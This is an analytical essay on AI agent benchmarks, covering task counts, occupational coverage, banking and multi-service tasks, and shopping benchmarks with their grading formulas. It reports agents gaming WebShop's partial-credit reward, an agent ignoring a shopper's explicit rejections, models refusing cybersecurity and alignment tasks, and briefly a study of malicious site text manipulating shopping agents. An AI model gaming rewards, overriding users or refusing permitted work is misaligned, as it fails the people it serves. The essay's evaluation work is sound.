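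In *How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?*, Huang (2026) replayed complete results for many agents with some of the tasks hidden, to find how small a part of a benchmark could replace the whole. The partial run had to match the full benchmark on which of two agents was better, with errors in at most 5% of cases, but it could leave up to a quarter of comparisons undecided. It also had to include tasks from every subject area or other main group. AppWorld needed 15% of its tasks, tau-bench 25%, and SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair, 90%.

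These figures can help save money, but they don't show that tau-bench has enough tasks. Huang asks whether a quarter of the tasks gives the same result as the full set. If one agent leads by a single task on the full set because of luck or a faulty grader, a subset that matches the full set will reproduce that mistake.

### Many short tasks or a few long ones

Programs can produce tasks much faster than people can. Sierra's *Benchmarking agents in collaborative real world scenarios* explains that a program generates tau2-bench's telecom tasks, so the designers don't have to write each scenario by hand. With a generator, researchers can also add one fault at a time and see when an agent begins to fail, which handwritten tasks rarely allow.

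But a generator can increase the number of tasks without adding much variety. Fifteen possible faults give 455 combinations of three, and an agent that doesn't know how to reset one setting will fail 91 of them. The effective sample size is much closer to the number of faults than to the number of combinations.

Language models can propose more varied tasks, but the results have so far needed a lot of human work. *OSWORLD 2.0* tried this and found unrealistic files, shallow tasks made of unrelated operations, and graders that did not allow for other valid solutions. It kept the method as a source of ideas, but people developed about 90% of the final tasks from their own research and experience. That was in the first half of 2026, and better models may already write better tasks.

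Long tasks provide more information than a single pass or fail. Each task in OSWorld 2.0 has about 27 checkpoints, for a total of more than 2,900, but checkpoints within a task are no more independent than tasks from the same template. An agent that misreads an expense policy at the start may miss most of the checkpoints that follow. If the correlation within each task were 0.5, the 2,900 checkpoints would provide only about as much information as 200 independent ones.

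Many short tasks are better for a developer checking whether a change made an agent worse. They are easy to repeat, and a paired comparison can detect a fairly small drop. But they are a poor guide to whether the agent can do an afternoon's work alone. For example, adding more two-minute tasks would not have revealed Claude Opus 4.8's low score on OSWorld 2.0.

A small set also lets people examine each failure. At a success rate of 20.6%, there are about 86 failed runs, which a small team can read in a few weeks. They can then tell whether each run failed because the agent forgot a constraint, the instruction was unclear or the grader rejected good work.

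## Which kinds of work and software the tasks cover

Adding tasks to a benchmark narrows the margin of error only for the kinds of work it already includes. A law firm would learn little about contract review from another 800 shopping tasks, even carefully checked ones. Testing agents in more environments can broaden coverage, but a new environment doesn't always add a new kind of work.

*AgentBench* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2024) has eight environments, five of them new and three adapted from earlier work, including WebShop. The published version has 1,014 test tasks, fewer than the 1,091 that Xie and colleagues counted.

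| Environment | Example task | Test tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Operating system | Make every file in a directory read-only, except the user's own | 144 |
| Database | Mark students who scored over 60 as having passed | 300 |
| Knowledge graph | Find which instruments Minnesota-born Nobel laureates play | 150 |
| Card game | Win a battle with a team of four fish | 20 |
| Lateral thinking puzzles | Explain a strange event by asking yes-or-no questions | 50 |
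| Household | Put a pan on the dining table in a simulated kitchen | 50 |
| Web shopping | Buy a product that matches a request | 200 |
| Web browsing | Book the cheapest flight from Beijing to Los Angeles in a given week | 100 |

The eight tasks differ a great deal as software but much less as work. A command line, a card game and a simulated kitchen accept different actions and return different kinds of text, so a model that copes with all eight can probably adapt to an unfamiliar format. The first three tasks suit a system administrator or a data analyst, the last two are personal errands, and Liu and colleagues classify the other three as games. None of the eight involves drafting a contract, scheduling a team or calming an angry customer.

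The three games make up only 12% of AgentBench's tasks but contribute about three-eighths of a typical model's overall score. AgentBench divides a model's result in each environment by the average result of all the models there, then averages the eight ratios, so the card game's 20 tasks count as much as the database's 300.

### Matching benchmark tasks to occupations

Measuring the variety of work requires a list of the work that people do. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues, 2026) uses O\*NET, a US government database that sorts 1,016 occupations into 23 job families, such as management, law, and computing and mathematics. O\*NET lists concrete tasks for each occupation. For example, accountants, in the business and finance family, prepare adjusting journal entries. The paper also takes 41 skills, such as getting information, from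 O\*NET's separate list of work activities.

They gathered 43 benchmarks with 72,342 tasks and labelled a sample of 10,288. For the larger benchmarks, they kept adding batches of five tasks until new batches turned up few new categories. GPT-5 received each task's instruction together with the full lists and named every path that applied, where a path runs from a broad category down to a detailed one. The coverage of a set of tasks *E* on a list *T* is

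*c*(*E*, *T*) = |*φ*(*E*)| / |*P*(*T*)|.

Here *φ*(*E*) is the set of paths that GPT-5 assigned to at least one task in *E*, and *P*(*T*) is the set of all paths in the list.

GPT-5 found no domain for 8.0% of the tasks and gave an invalid one for 0.8%. People checked some of the other labels, but the paper gives two different descriptions of this check. In the main text, two annotators reviewed 90 tasks and agreed with the model on about 91% of domains and 89% of skills. In an appendix, three graduate students reviewed 20 tasks from each benchmark, with agreement of 92% and 93%. Some disagreements had no clear answer. For example, building a music recommendation system could belong to media or computing.

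Results for some of the benchmarks appear below, along with *GDPval*, an OpenAI test made up of professional assignments. A few task counts differ from the official ones.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Domain coverage | Job families | Skill coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | 12,251 | 8.7% | 2 | 12.2% |
| SWE-bench | 2,294 | 13.0% | 3 | 17.1% |
| WorkArena | 16,833 | 26.1% | 6 | 22.0% |
| OSWorld | 418 | 30.4% | 7 | 46.3% |
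| AppWorld | 732 | 30.4% | 7 | 36.6% |
| WebArena | 812 | 39.1% | 9 | 43.9% |
| GDPval | 220 | 47.8% | 11 | 58.5% |
| All 43 benchmarks | 72,342 | 56.5% | 13 | 85.4% |

Size clearly doesn't guarantee variety. WorkArena has 76 times as many tasks as the GDPval set but covers about half as many job families.

### What the coverage figures count

The job family column is inferred from the study's domain percentages, which are all multiples of 1/23. WebShop's 8.7% is 2/23, OSWorld's 30.4% is 7/23, and the combined 56.5% is 13/23. O\*NET has 23 job families, so the percentages are almost certainly shares of job families, not of the full paths in the formula. Counting individual occupations would be very unlikely to give multiples of 1/23 for all 43 benchmarks.

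A single task is therefore enough to cover a whole family. A benchmark with 98 programming tasks, one legal task and one nursing task would cover 3 of the 23 families, or 13%, the same as if it divided its tasks evenly among the three fields. The criteria for belonging to a family also seem loose. WebArena's tasks on replica sites for shopping, forums, software projects and site management cover nine families, more than OSWorld's tasks, which span a whole computer. GPT-5 may have assigned some tasks by topic, as with the music recommendation system, even when the activity was an ordinary web task.

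Most of the skill figures are multiples of 1/41, so they are based on the most detailed skills on the list. The domain figures are based on very broad kinds of work, which makes the contrast between 85.4% for skills and 56.5% for domains hard to interpret. Wang and colleagues reasonably explain the gap by noting that many occupations share the same skills, but a count of individual occupations would probably have put domain coverage far lower.

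Computing and mathematics dominates the benchmarks, though it accounts for 7.6% of US employment. Of the 19,179 labels assigned to tasks, management receives 1.4%, architecture and engineering 0.7%, and law 0.3%. There are more labels than sampled tasks, presumably because a task that touches several families counts once in each. Law has fewer than 60 labels across 43 benchmarks. Even that count is uncertain, because roughly one label in ten is open to dispute and a few mislabelled programming tasks could change it noticeably.

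Much of the work in the neglected fields is digital. A language model sorted each occupation's tasks into digital and physical, and labeled 88% of management work and 70% of legal work as digital. These figures probably overstate how much of this work an agent could do on a computer, because the model had to apply one of the two labels even to tasks like a difficult conversation with an employee. Still, managers and lawyers do much of their work in documents, spreadsheets and email, which agents can already use.

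The tasks are similarly unbalanced in the skills they cover. They concentrate on getting information and working with computers. Wang and colleagues attribute 3.1% of US employment to the first skill and 2.4% to the second, weighting each occupation by how important the skill is to it. Very few tasks involve interacting with other people. Outside computing, business and office work, tasks also tend to be simple, and most need no more than six basic steps.

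The study leaves out ToolBench, AgentBench and tau-bench, although tau-bench seems to meet both of the study's conditions, being interactive and related to work. Including it would strengthen the coverage of customer interaction but probably wouldn't raise the 56.5%, because O\*NET places customer service representatives in office and administrative support, a job family that other benchmarks already cover.

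### Banking support and its 698 documents

A benchmark can test something new within a kind of work that earlier tasks already cover. *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) adds banking support to the tau-bench family, whose airline and retail tasks are also customer service. In those earlier tasks, the agent starts with the company's policy and nearly all its tools. In the banking tasks, it has to look up the rules in 698 documents, which also mention 51 tools that the agent can use only after it has found them.

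In one task, a customer has lost a wallet and asks the agent to freeze a card. The bank's rules for that card and the customer's transaction history mean that the agent has to cancel it instead. On average, each of the 97 tasks requires information from 18.6 documents and 9.5 tool calls. Shi and colleagues varied what the agent received:

| Documents available to the agent | Success rate |
|---|---|
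| None | about 2%, averaged over the models |
| All 698, pasted into the prompt | about 12% for the best models |
| All 698, through search | 25.5% for the best model |
| Only those needed for the task | 39.7% for the best model |

The 2% comes from two tasks in which the agent passes by not inventing an answer. The second row is more surprising, since an agent with everything in its prompt can't fail to retrieve a document. Apparently the hundreds of irrelevant pages hurt its performance. With search, GPT-5.2 led Claude Opus 4.5 by less than one point, or three successes in 388 attempts.

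Finding the right documents is only part of the difficulty. Claude Opus 4.5's success rate rose from 24.7% to just 39.7% when it received exactly the documents it needed. Some failures came from acting in the wrong order. One customer wants to dispute a transaction and raise a credit limit, but the bank automatically rejects an increase while a dispute is open. Agents often handled the requests in the order the customer made them, opening the dispute first.

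By May 2026, the best success rate had risen to 37.4%. The documents may be easier to use than a real bank's. Language models wrote them from a structured table of products and rules, and people then edited them. This keeps them consistent, while real company manuals often contradict one another or go out of date.

### Requests that span several services

A single request can span several domains. Someone planning an evening out may want a table near the theatre and a cake delivered to the restaurant. *VitaBench* (Meituan LongCat team, 2025) tests agents on services like those that the Chinese company Meituan offers. It has 100 tasks each for delivery, in-store services and travel, and another 100 that combine these domains.

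| Type of task | Tools | Points to reason about, on average | Success rate, all models | Success rate, o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-store services | 24 | 5.6 | 42.1% | 53.5% |
| Delivery | 20 | 7.4 | 38.0% | 53.5% |
| Travel | 38 | 9.7 | 20.7% | 37.8% |
| Combined | 66 | 10.3 | 16.2% | 30.0% |

The LongCat team reports this as a drop from 48.3% to 30.0% for o3, the best model. The first figure averages the three single-service results. Compared with travel alone, the drop is less than eight points, and travel tasks require almost as much reasoning as combined ones. A combined task also gives the agent more chances to fail. An agent that completes 53.5% of delivery requests and 53.5% of in-store requests would complete one of each about 29% of the time if the two outcomes were independent. VitaBench's combined tasks are not simply pairs of its other tasks, but the calculation shows that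 a drop of this size can occur without any special weakness at switching between services.

*T1-BENCH* (Winata, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) went further, with tasks that involve up to 11 services. Success fell steeply beyond three or four, and all 12 models scored zero on tasks with eight or 11. These zeros are weaker evidence than they seem, because only ten task templates involve that many services, and Winata and colleagues deliberately made them vague so that the agent would have to work out what the user meant. To pass, an agent must make every expected tool call with the expected parameters and output, so it can still fail after choosing a reasonable interpretation of an ambiguous request.

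Exact matching would produce a steep decline anyway. An agent with a 70% chance of matching the expected calls for each service would match all of them 24% of the time with four services, 6% with eight and 2% with 11. Scores on single-service tasks also vary widely. On food and dining, the models averaged a 3.5% chance of succeeding at least once in three attempts, lower than on several of the combined tasks. Winata and colleagues suggest that this is because the service has 15 tools, more than any other.

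Benchmark designers use the word "domain" so loosely that their domain counts can't be compared with one another, or with O\*NET coverage. T1-Bench advertises 25 domains, which consist of 11 travel and leisure services, with bars, cafes and desserts counted separately, and 14 combinations of those services. The T1-Bench paper's comparison of benchmarks lists 12 domains for SWE-bench, which are the code repositories its tasks come from. Wang and colleagues would put all of those tasks in three job families. The same comparison lists 49 domains for ToolBench, which are categories of web service.

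*Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* isolates the effect of mixing domains by keeping the tasks the same and changing only the available tools. Its test set, General AgentBench, contains 496 tasks from seven benchmarks of search, coding, reasoning and tool use. Ten models attempted each task twice, first with only the tools meant for it, then with the tools of all seven benchmarks, from which they had to choose the ones that applied.

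Every model's average score fell, by between 7% and 31% of its original level. GPT-5's average dropped from 60.9 to 47.1, and its score on the tau2-bench tasks dropped from 60% to 32%. Claude Sonnet 4.5's average fell by only 3.4 points. Since the tasks had not become longer or harder, most of the loss must come from the wider choice of tools and the longer instructions that came with it. A company that connects one agent to all its systems should expect lower success rates than those on separate benchmarks, at least with models of that generation.

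The extra tools sometimes helped. Claude Sonnet 4.5's score on BrowseComp, a difficult web-search test, rose from 16.2% to 23.1% with them. In a logged search for a particular language model, an agent with the full set of tools queried the catalogue of the model-sharing site Hugging Face directly and found details that several rounds of web searches had missed.

### Free software and mostly English tasks

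The choice of software narrows a benchmark further. OSWorld's main set runs on Ubuntu, with free programs such as LibreOffice, GIMP and the Thunderbird email client. Researchers can copy and reset these without buying a licence for every virtual machine, and anyone can repeat the test. But most offices use Microsoft's programs, and only OSWorld's 43 additional Windows tasks involve them. An agent that can build a chart in LibreOffice might succeed less often in Excel because the menus are different, or more often because it may have seen far more Excel tutorials in training.

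Specialised business software is even rarer. WorkArena uses ServiceNow, a commercial platform for running IT and office services, and CRMArena covers the management of customer records. Neither tests how an agent would handle a hospital's patient records or an architect's drawing program. Many firms also depend on old in-house systems that no outside benchmark can include, so they would have to write their own tasks to test agents on them.

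Most of the tasks are also in English. The survey *Datasets for Large Language Models* (2024) lists AgentBench as an English test and mentions SuperCLUE-Agent as an attempt at a Chinese one. T1-Bench uses only locations in the United States, and Winata and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't test other languages. *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes Artificial Analysis' main index, a newer collection of nine tests, as primarily text-based and in English. Artificial Analysis measures multilingual performance separately.

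VitaBench is an exception because most of its data is in Chinese. Comparing its results with those of English benchmarks wouldn't show how much language matters, since the tasks differ in other ways too. The LongCat team is preparing an English version, which would allow a direct comparison if the tasks stay the same. For agents that deal with the public, the comparison should also include spelling mistakes and regional expressions, which Shi and colleagues left out when simulating banking customers.

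### Why easily checked work dominates

Wang and colleagues attribute the imbalance between fields to benchmark designers favouring work with instructions that are easy to write and results that are easy to verify. Software repair is especially convenient because a public code repository often contains a description of the bug, the program that needs fixing and automated tests for the repaired version, which can serve as the instruction, the environment and the grader.

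The designer of a legal benchmark has to invent a client or get permission to use confidential files, and then needs lawyers to judge the agent's memo. Management work is even harder to test. If an agent recommends moving two people to another project, the effects may take months to appear, and nobody can rerun the project without the move to compare the results.

Convenience also affects the choice of tasks within a field. A program can check whether an agent found the notice period in a contract, but can't easily check whether the agent gave sound advice about signing. A hundred tasks of the first kind would raise law's share of the benchmarks while testing only a small part of a lawyer's job. Sun and colleagues (2026) worked with more than 250 industry experts on *Agents' Last Exam*, a benchmark that spans 55 fields, but it too accepts only tasks with verifiable outcomes.

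In GDPval, experts in each occupation compare two outputs, choose the better one and explain why. This method can grade work with no single right answer, such as a report or a presentation, but each new model takes more of the experts' time unless a model does the grading.

VitaBench uses a language model to grade each task against a written checklist, with items such as a restaurant being within 500 metres. In a trial on the combined tasks, the model's verdicts matched human ones 95% of the time. Without the checklist, they matched only 22% of the time, and the model passed 91% of the runs instead of 20%. Language models can evidently judge more open-ended work, but someone who knows the field must first write down what a good result contains, which, for legal advice, may be as hard as the task itself.

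Programming benchmarks don't test the specialist knowledge that other fields require. The focus on programming may still do less harm than it appears to, because code can automate work in many fields, and Wang and colleagues accept that better programming agents could speed up other kinds of work. An agent that writes good scripts will reconcile accounts faster, for example, but it also needs to know which expenses the tax authority allows.

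### Disagreement over which work to test

Recent benchmarks use different rules to choose which kinds of work to cover. In *Agents' Last Exam*, Sun and colleagues start from the workforce, using the US occupational classification to define fields and leaving out physical industries. GDPval starts from economic value, drawing its 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to US GDP.

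Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, reject both approaches. They argue that AI's effects are spread very unevenly across the economy and that many tasks already don't justify the price of the strongest models, so a benchmark for tracking those models should concentrate on the work where they matter most. Their benchmark, GDPx, has 206 tasks in 11 domains, including chip design, cybersecurity, biology, finance, law and research on improving AI itself. It deliberately omits government and real estate.

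This is a good argument for what GDPx tries to do. If two models both handle routine property listings well, adding more listings won't show which is better at designing a chip. GDPx also leaves plenty of room for improvement, since GPT-6.2 Astra led in late November 2026 with only 19.3%, ahead of Claude Fable 5.2 with 16.4%. (The lead amounts to about six tasks, too few to rule out luck.)

The approach is less useful to someone who runs an estate agency or a tax office. It also relies on the designers' forecast of where AI will matter. If models became unexpectedly good at processing planning applications, GDPx would not show it, but a benchmark that sampled occupations broadly might.

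The choice of domains also affects the ranking. Some of the strongest models refuse certain tasks in cybersecurity, biology and alignment (the study of how to make AI systems behave as intended), or have safety filters that block them, and GDPx counts these as failures. Kan and colleagues publish a second ranking without those three domains, and consider both rankings defensible. The full ranking is more useful to a company that wants help with cybersecurity, because a model that refuses the work can't help.

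Much of the disagreement is about weights. If an agent's success rate in domain *d* is *s*_d and that domain has weight *w*_d, with the weights adding up to 1, its overall score is

*S* = Σ_d *w*_d *s*_d.

Suppose an agent completes 80% of programming tasks, 30% of legal ones and 20% of management ones. It would score 74.5% on a benchmark whose tasks are 90% programming, 5% legal and 5% management. A firm whose work is 20% programming, 40% legal and 40% management should expect it to complete 36% of tasks. If the benchmark publishes results for each domain, readers can apply their own weights, and nobody has to settle on one correct set.

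Reweighting, however, requires enough tasks in every domain. GDPx averages about 19 tasks per domain, and if each is scored pass or fail, a 20% success rate in one domain has a margin of error of about ±18 points. Ten job families aren't covered by any of the 43 benchmarks in Wang and colleagues' study, so they have no success rates to reweight.

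## Shopping tasks: from finding a product to completing a purchase

Shopping benchmarks cover a narrow field. WebShop's tasks fall into only two of the 23 job families in Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues' study of occupations. But a purchase has familiar stages, so it is easy to see where a benchmark starts and stops.

WebShop starts after the buyer has decided what to buy and stops at the "Buy" button. Yao and colleagues filled a simulated shop with real Amazon listings for fashion, make-up, electronics, furniture and food. The agent receives a request of about 16 words and moves between search pages, results pages, product pages and pages of further details. It can type a search or click a button, for example to open a product, select a size or buy. Each search returns the 50 closest matches, and the same words always bring up the same products.

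Crowdworkers wrote each request while looking at a particular product. They had to mention at least one of its attributes and one of its options, such as colour or size. The request also sets a price limit above the product's price, so the shop always has at least one product that fits.

### How WebShop scores a nearly correct purchase

When the agent clicks "Buy", a program calculates a reward between 0 and 1:

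*r* = *r*_type × (|*U*_att ∩ *Y*_att| + |*U*_opt ∩ *Y*_opt| + **1**[*y*_price ≤ *u*_price]) / (|*U*_att| + |*U*_opt| + 1).

*U*_att and *U*_opt are the attributes and options in the request, and *Y*_att and *Y*_opt are those of the product the agent bought. The term in square brackets is 1 if the price *y*_price is within the limit *u*_price, and 0 otherwise.

One request is for black-and-blue sneakers with "puffy soles" that suit rainy weather, for less than $90. The grader checks two attributes ("waterproof" and "soft sole"), one option (the colour) and the price, so the denominator is 4. An agent that buys waterproof black-and-blue sneakers with hard soles for $75 meets three of the four requirements and earns 0.75. The purchase counts as 75 points towards the average score but as a failure in the success rate. Any product that meets all four requirements would earn full marks, even if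 it isn't the one the crowdworker saw.

Every requirement has the same weight. If the request had also specified a size, the wrong size would have lowered the score no more than the wrong soles.

The factor *r*_type is 1 for the right kind of product and can fall to 0.5, 0.1 or 0 for the wrong kind. It stops an agent from earning full marks with plant-based meat when the buyer wants butter, even if both are "non-GMO" and come in packs of two. (The published condition for 0.5 is probably a misprint, since it would halve the reward even for the exact product the crowdworker saw.)

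Partial credit is easy to earn. A simple rule that pastes the request into the search box and buys the first result, without choosing any options, averaged 45.6 points but fully met only 9.6% of requests. Training an agent to maximise the reward can also favour partial success. When Yao and colleagues added such training to an agent that had learned by imitating people, its average score rose from 59.9 to 62.4 points, but its success rate barely changed, from 29.1% to 28.7%. The agent also looked at fewer products and chose the right options less often.

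Choosing was harder than searching. Yao and colleagues wrote a program with access to the hidden attributes that tried every search result with every combination of options. It searched only once, using the request itself as the query, and succeeded 85.4% of the time, compared with 59.6% for the best human shoppers.

Some of those human failures were grading errors. The grader matches exact wording, so it can reject a product listed as "easy carry" when the buyer wants something "lightweight". When Yao and colleagues manually rescored 100 purchases by the best shoppers, the average rose from 81.5 to 89.9 points. In *Towards an Enhanced, Faithful, and Adaptable Web Interaction Environment*, Yang, Chen and Narasimhan listed this mismatch and gaps in content among WebShop's shortcomings. They also surveyed 75 people about useful shopping features that WebShop lacked.

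### The stages that WebShop leaves out

| Stage of a purchase | Does WebShop test it? |
|---|---|
| Working out what the buyer wants | No, the request is complete and the buyer can't answer questions |
| Finding and comparing products within a shop | Yes |
| Comparing shops | No, there is only one |
| Checking stock and delivery | No |
| Applying discounts | No, the grader uses the listed price |
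| Paying | No, the task ends at "Buy", without an address or a card |
| Returning the product | No |

tau-bench's retail tasks include returns, but there the agent works for the shop.

Five later benchmarks cover some of the other stages. *DeepShop* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) adds live shops, search filters and sorting orders. *ShoppingBench* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) adds vouchers and budgets to test discounts, while *WebMall* (Peeters, Steiner and colleagues, 2025) has agents compare prices across four shops built for the benchmark. *ShoppingComp* (Tou, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tests product searches on the open web, and experts wrote many of its requests. *ShopSimulator* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lets the agent question a simulated shopper.

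| Benchmark | Tasks | Shops | Can the agent question the buyer? | Live prices? | Best reported result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | 12,087 (500 for testing) | 1 simulated | No | No | 29.1% (trained agent, 2022) |
| DeepShop | 150, from a pool of 600 | Live shops | No | Yes | 32.0% (Browser Use, 2025) |
| ShoppingBench | 3,310 (900 for testing) | 1 simulated marketplace with many sellers | No | No | 48.7% (trained Qwen3-4B, 2025); 48.2% (GPT-4.1) |
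| WebMall | 91 | 4 simulated | No | No | 63% of cheapest-product searches (GPT-5.4, 2026) |
| ShoppingComp | 145 | Open web | No | Yes | F1 of 22.7% (Gemini Deep Research, 2025) |
| ShopSimulator | 28,147 (about 2,800 for testing) | 1 simulated | Yes, in two of four settings | No | 32.7% (GPT-5, average of the four settings, published 2026) |

The results are not comparable with one another. ShoppingComp's F1 score, for instance, combines the share of recommended products that are correct with the share of correct products that the agent found. Most of the models tested are also well behind current ones, so the scores are better evidence of which stages were difficult than of what agents can do now.

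### Finding out what the buyer wants

In practice, the person who wants the sneakers might begin with "I need shoes for walking to work," and a good shop assistant would ask about the weather, the budget and the colour. In WebShop the buyer has already supplied these details, and the reward depends only on requirements in the request, so asking a question could not reveal anything that affects the score. *Evaluating Open-Weight E-Commerce Agents with Environment-Grounded Verification* (2026) notes that ShoppingBench and WebMall also specify the task up front.

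Removing details from WebShop requests can make it useful for the agent to ask questions. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) removes the attributes and options from some requests, leaving only the product type and price, as in "sneakers under $90". It leaves other requests complete and tests whether the agent can tell which ones call for a question. *ChatShop* (2024) also hid the details and allowed the agent five questions, which a simulated shopper answered in fewer than five words each.

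ShopSimulator most directly measures how much a complete request helps an agent. Its products come from the Chinese marketplace Taobao, with about 120 similar items in each of the smallest categories. Annotators wrote each request so that only one product would satisfy it. Wang, Wu and colleagues used these requests in two settings. In one, the agent received the whole request. In the other, a language model playing the shopper started with a vague request and revealed details only when the agent asked.

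| Model | Success with the full request | Success when the agent has to ask |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 40.8% | 29.3% |
| o3 | 33.7% | 31.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 30.3% | 38.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 29.1% | 23.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 25.3% | 29.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 14.1% | 6.5% |

Twelve of the 14 models did worse when they had to ask for details than when they received the full request. GPT-5 scored more than ten points higher than Claude Sonnet 4 with the full request, but nine points lower in conversation. A company that chose a shopping assistant from single-request scores could easily pick one that does worse in conversation.

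Two models may have improved because conversation helped as well as hindered. The annotators had described products indirectly, in everyday language, and the shopper's answers may have been plainer. The shopper could also reject a suggestion before the agent bought it. In addition, the agent had 40 actions instead of 30. The difference between the columns therefore measures the whole change from a written request to a conversation, not just the drop in performance from having to ask questions.

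Claude Sonnet 4 made many hasty purchases in its failed runs. Nearly 80% of its purchasing errors involved either not confirming the details or ignoring an explicit rejection. In other runs, a profile of the shopper's age, spending habits and favourite brands replaced part of the request. The agent ignored some of this information in 56% of the personalisation errors. In another 36%, it treated a general preference as a strict requirement.

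In newer benchmarks, the buyer's wishes come from more sources. *EComAgentBench* (Du, Li and Zhang, 2026) divides them between the request, a profile that the agent must look up, and scripted answers to the agent's questions. The grader labels each requirement with its source, so a developer can tell whether the agent missed something in the profile or failed to ask. The benchmark has 662 tasks and allows 100 tool calls for each. *RealWorldShop* (2026) has about 1,200 scenarios. In one, somebody with a small flat wants "something useful for my kitchen". *MMShopBench* (2026) takes its conversations from real shoppers' logs and includes images as well as text.

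An agent's questions help only if the buyer can answer them. Someone buying a first vacuum cleaner may not know how much suction they need or whether they would mind the noise. *Beyond expert users* (2026) argues that agents should help people construct their preferences, not just elicit them. A benchmark with a hidden target product can't easily test this because the simulated shopper's wishes are fixed before the conversation starts, as in tau-bench.

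Even recent models rarely ask clarifying questions. In *PersonaCUABench* (2026), which tests computer use in general, users most often left out requirements when looking for information. On those tasks, GPT-6 Astra asked a question in 23.0% of cases, Claude Opus 5.5 in 11.8%, and no other model in more than 5%. Of the 609 questions the models asked in total, only 24% concerned something the user had omitted, while 53% were about requirements already in the request. The simulated users also sometimes gave unhelpful answers. When one agent asked which year the user meant, all four personas named a year for which the website had no data, and the agent failed each time. It had passed when given the original request, without asking a question.

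### Comparing shops and checking the product

Peeters and colleagues stocked WebMall's four shops with 4,421 real offers for electronics, taken from hundreds of online shops. The shops have different layouts and categories, and may describe the same product in different words. To find the cheapest Samsung Galaxy S24 Plus, for example, the agent has to search all four shops, recognise which offers are for that model, keep track of the prices and submit the web address of the cheapest offer.

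A task that asks for every matching offer counts as a success only if the agent submits the complete list with nothing extra. Given a text listing of each page, GPT-5.4 completed 64% of the searches with vague requirements but had an F1 score of 85%, so many of its failures were nearly complete lists.

GPT-5.4 succeeded on at most 69% of searches for a specific product and 63% of searches for the cheapest one. When it had the text listing, it completed every task that only required adding a given product to the basket or filling in the checkout form. It completed at most six of the eight tasks that required both finding the cheapest offer and buying it. These results suggest that an agent is more likely to buy the wrong product than to get stuck at the checkout, although Peeters and colleagues used simple forms that didn't process payments.

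The prices in WebMall date from October 2024 and never change. The product with the lowest price may also not be the cheapest once delivery is added. DeepShop comes closer to these parts of shopping, because its requests can specify free delivery, availability, a minimum customer rating or a return policy, and the agent works on live sites. To build it, Lyu and colleagues started from 50 simple requests, had GPT-4o write new ones for other product categories, and then made them harder over five rounds. The web agents' average success rate fell from 28.5% on the easy requests to about 10% on the hard ones. Some failures were mechanical, such as when one agent could not set a price range because it could not drag the slider.

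On a live site, though, it can be hard to tell whether the agent or the shop caused a failure. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026) reverses the usual test: it keeps the task the same and compares merchants to see which shops an agent can use.

ShoppingComp adds the knowledge needed to translate a buyer's situation into a specification. A request for a rice cooker for three or four people, for instance, implies a capacity of about three litres. Tou and colleagues compared the recommended products with lists that people had checked:

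| | Recommended products that were correct | Correct products found | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 38.5% | 24.6% | 30.0% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 21.2% | 24.4% | 22.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 13.5% | 26.0% | 17.8% |

GPT-5.2 found slightly more of the correct products than the experts did, but only about one in seven of its recommendations was right. It searched widely but failed to discard products that broke one of the requirements. The gap with the experts may be somewhat exaggerated, because Tou and colleagues removed questions that most of the tested agents answered correctly but removed none for being easy for people.

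Another 48 requests contain a safety trap, such as a buyer who plans to install an appliance dangerously or use a skincare product that could cause irritation. Experts gave a suitable warning or a safer alternative in 77% of these cases, compared with 38% for ChatGPT's deep research tool and 37% for GPT-5. Such a purchase would receive a full score in WebShop if the product matched the request.

### Discounts and delivery fees

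A discount can change which purchase is best. Suppose a buyer's basket comes to $95, and the buyer can use either a coupon for 10% off, up to $8, or one for $20 off orders of at least $100. With the first coupon, the buyer pays $87. Adding a $6 pair of socks brings the order to $101, and the second coupon reduces it to $81. An agent that chooses the products before looking at the coupons would miss the cheaper order.

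ShoppingBench includes such rules in one of its four types of task. Wang, Xiao and colleagues tested GPT-4.1 on 250 tasks of most types:

| Type of task | Success rate of GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|
| Find one product from its description | 59.6% |
| Work out a fact, then find the product | 62.0% |
| Find one seller that stocks several products | 46.4% |
| Buy products within a budget, using a voucher | 30.4% |

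The success rate was 16 points lower on voucher tasks than on single-seller tasks, probably because the agent had to do arithmetic and stay within a budget. The products may also have been harder to find, but their number doesn't explain the gap, since voucher tasks involve 2.8 products on average and single-seller tasks 3.0. The grader checks that the products match and the total is within the budget, so the agent doesn't need to find the largest possible discount.

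The scores may partly reflect faulty tasks. In one published failure, the buyer wants a textbook on the subject that the mathematician Kunihiko Kodaira studied when he entered university in 1922. The agent chose mathematics, but the expected answer was physics. Kodaira was born in 1915, so the question must be about somebody else.

*ComboShoppingBench* (2026) makes the calculation harder with delivery fees and five or six coupons per task, some of them decoys. Of its 291 tasks, 151 are for products, 90 are for takeaway or rapid delivery, and 50 combine the two. To make sure each task can be solved, a program first assembles a suitable basket, then creates the coupons, works out the lowest price they allow and sets the budget accordingly. The agent can submit a different basket if it meets the request.

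### Why agents rarely pay with real money

A real purchase can't simply be reset before the next run. If a benchmark had 100 purchases averaging $50, one run would cost $5,000 and leave 100 parcels to return. Measuring pass^8, which requires running each task eight times, would leave 800. The orders would also tie up stock that real customers want, and the shop or the bank might block the account after a few dozen orders.

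Most benchmarks therefore stop before payment or use an invented customer. *Who Pays the Price?* (2026), which tests whether malicious text on a shopping site can manipulate an agent, uses WebArena's replica shop with made-up accounts, addresses and payment details. The agent can complete the checkout and the grader can inspect the resulting order, but no money moves. This setup tests whether the agent orders the right thing, but it leaves out declined cards, banks' requests to confirm a payment, and whether an agent that gets no response will pay twice.

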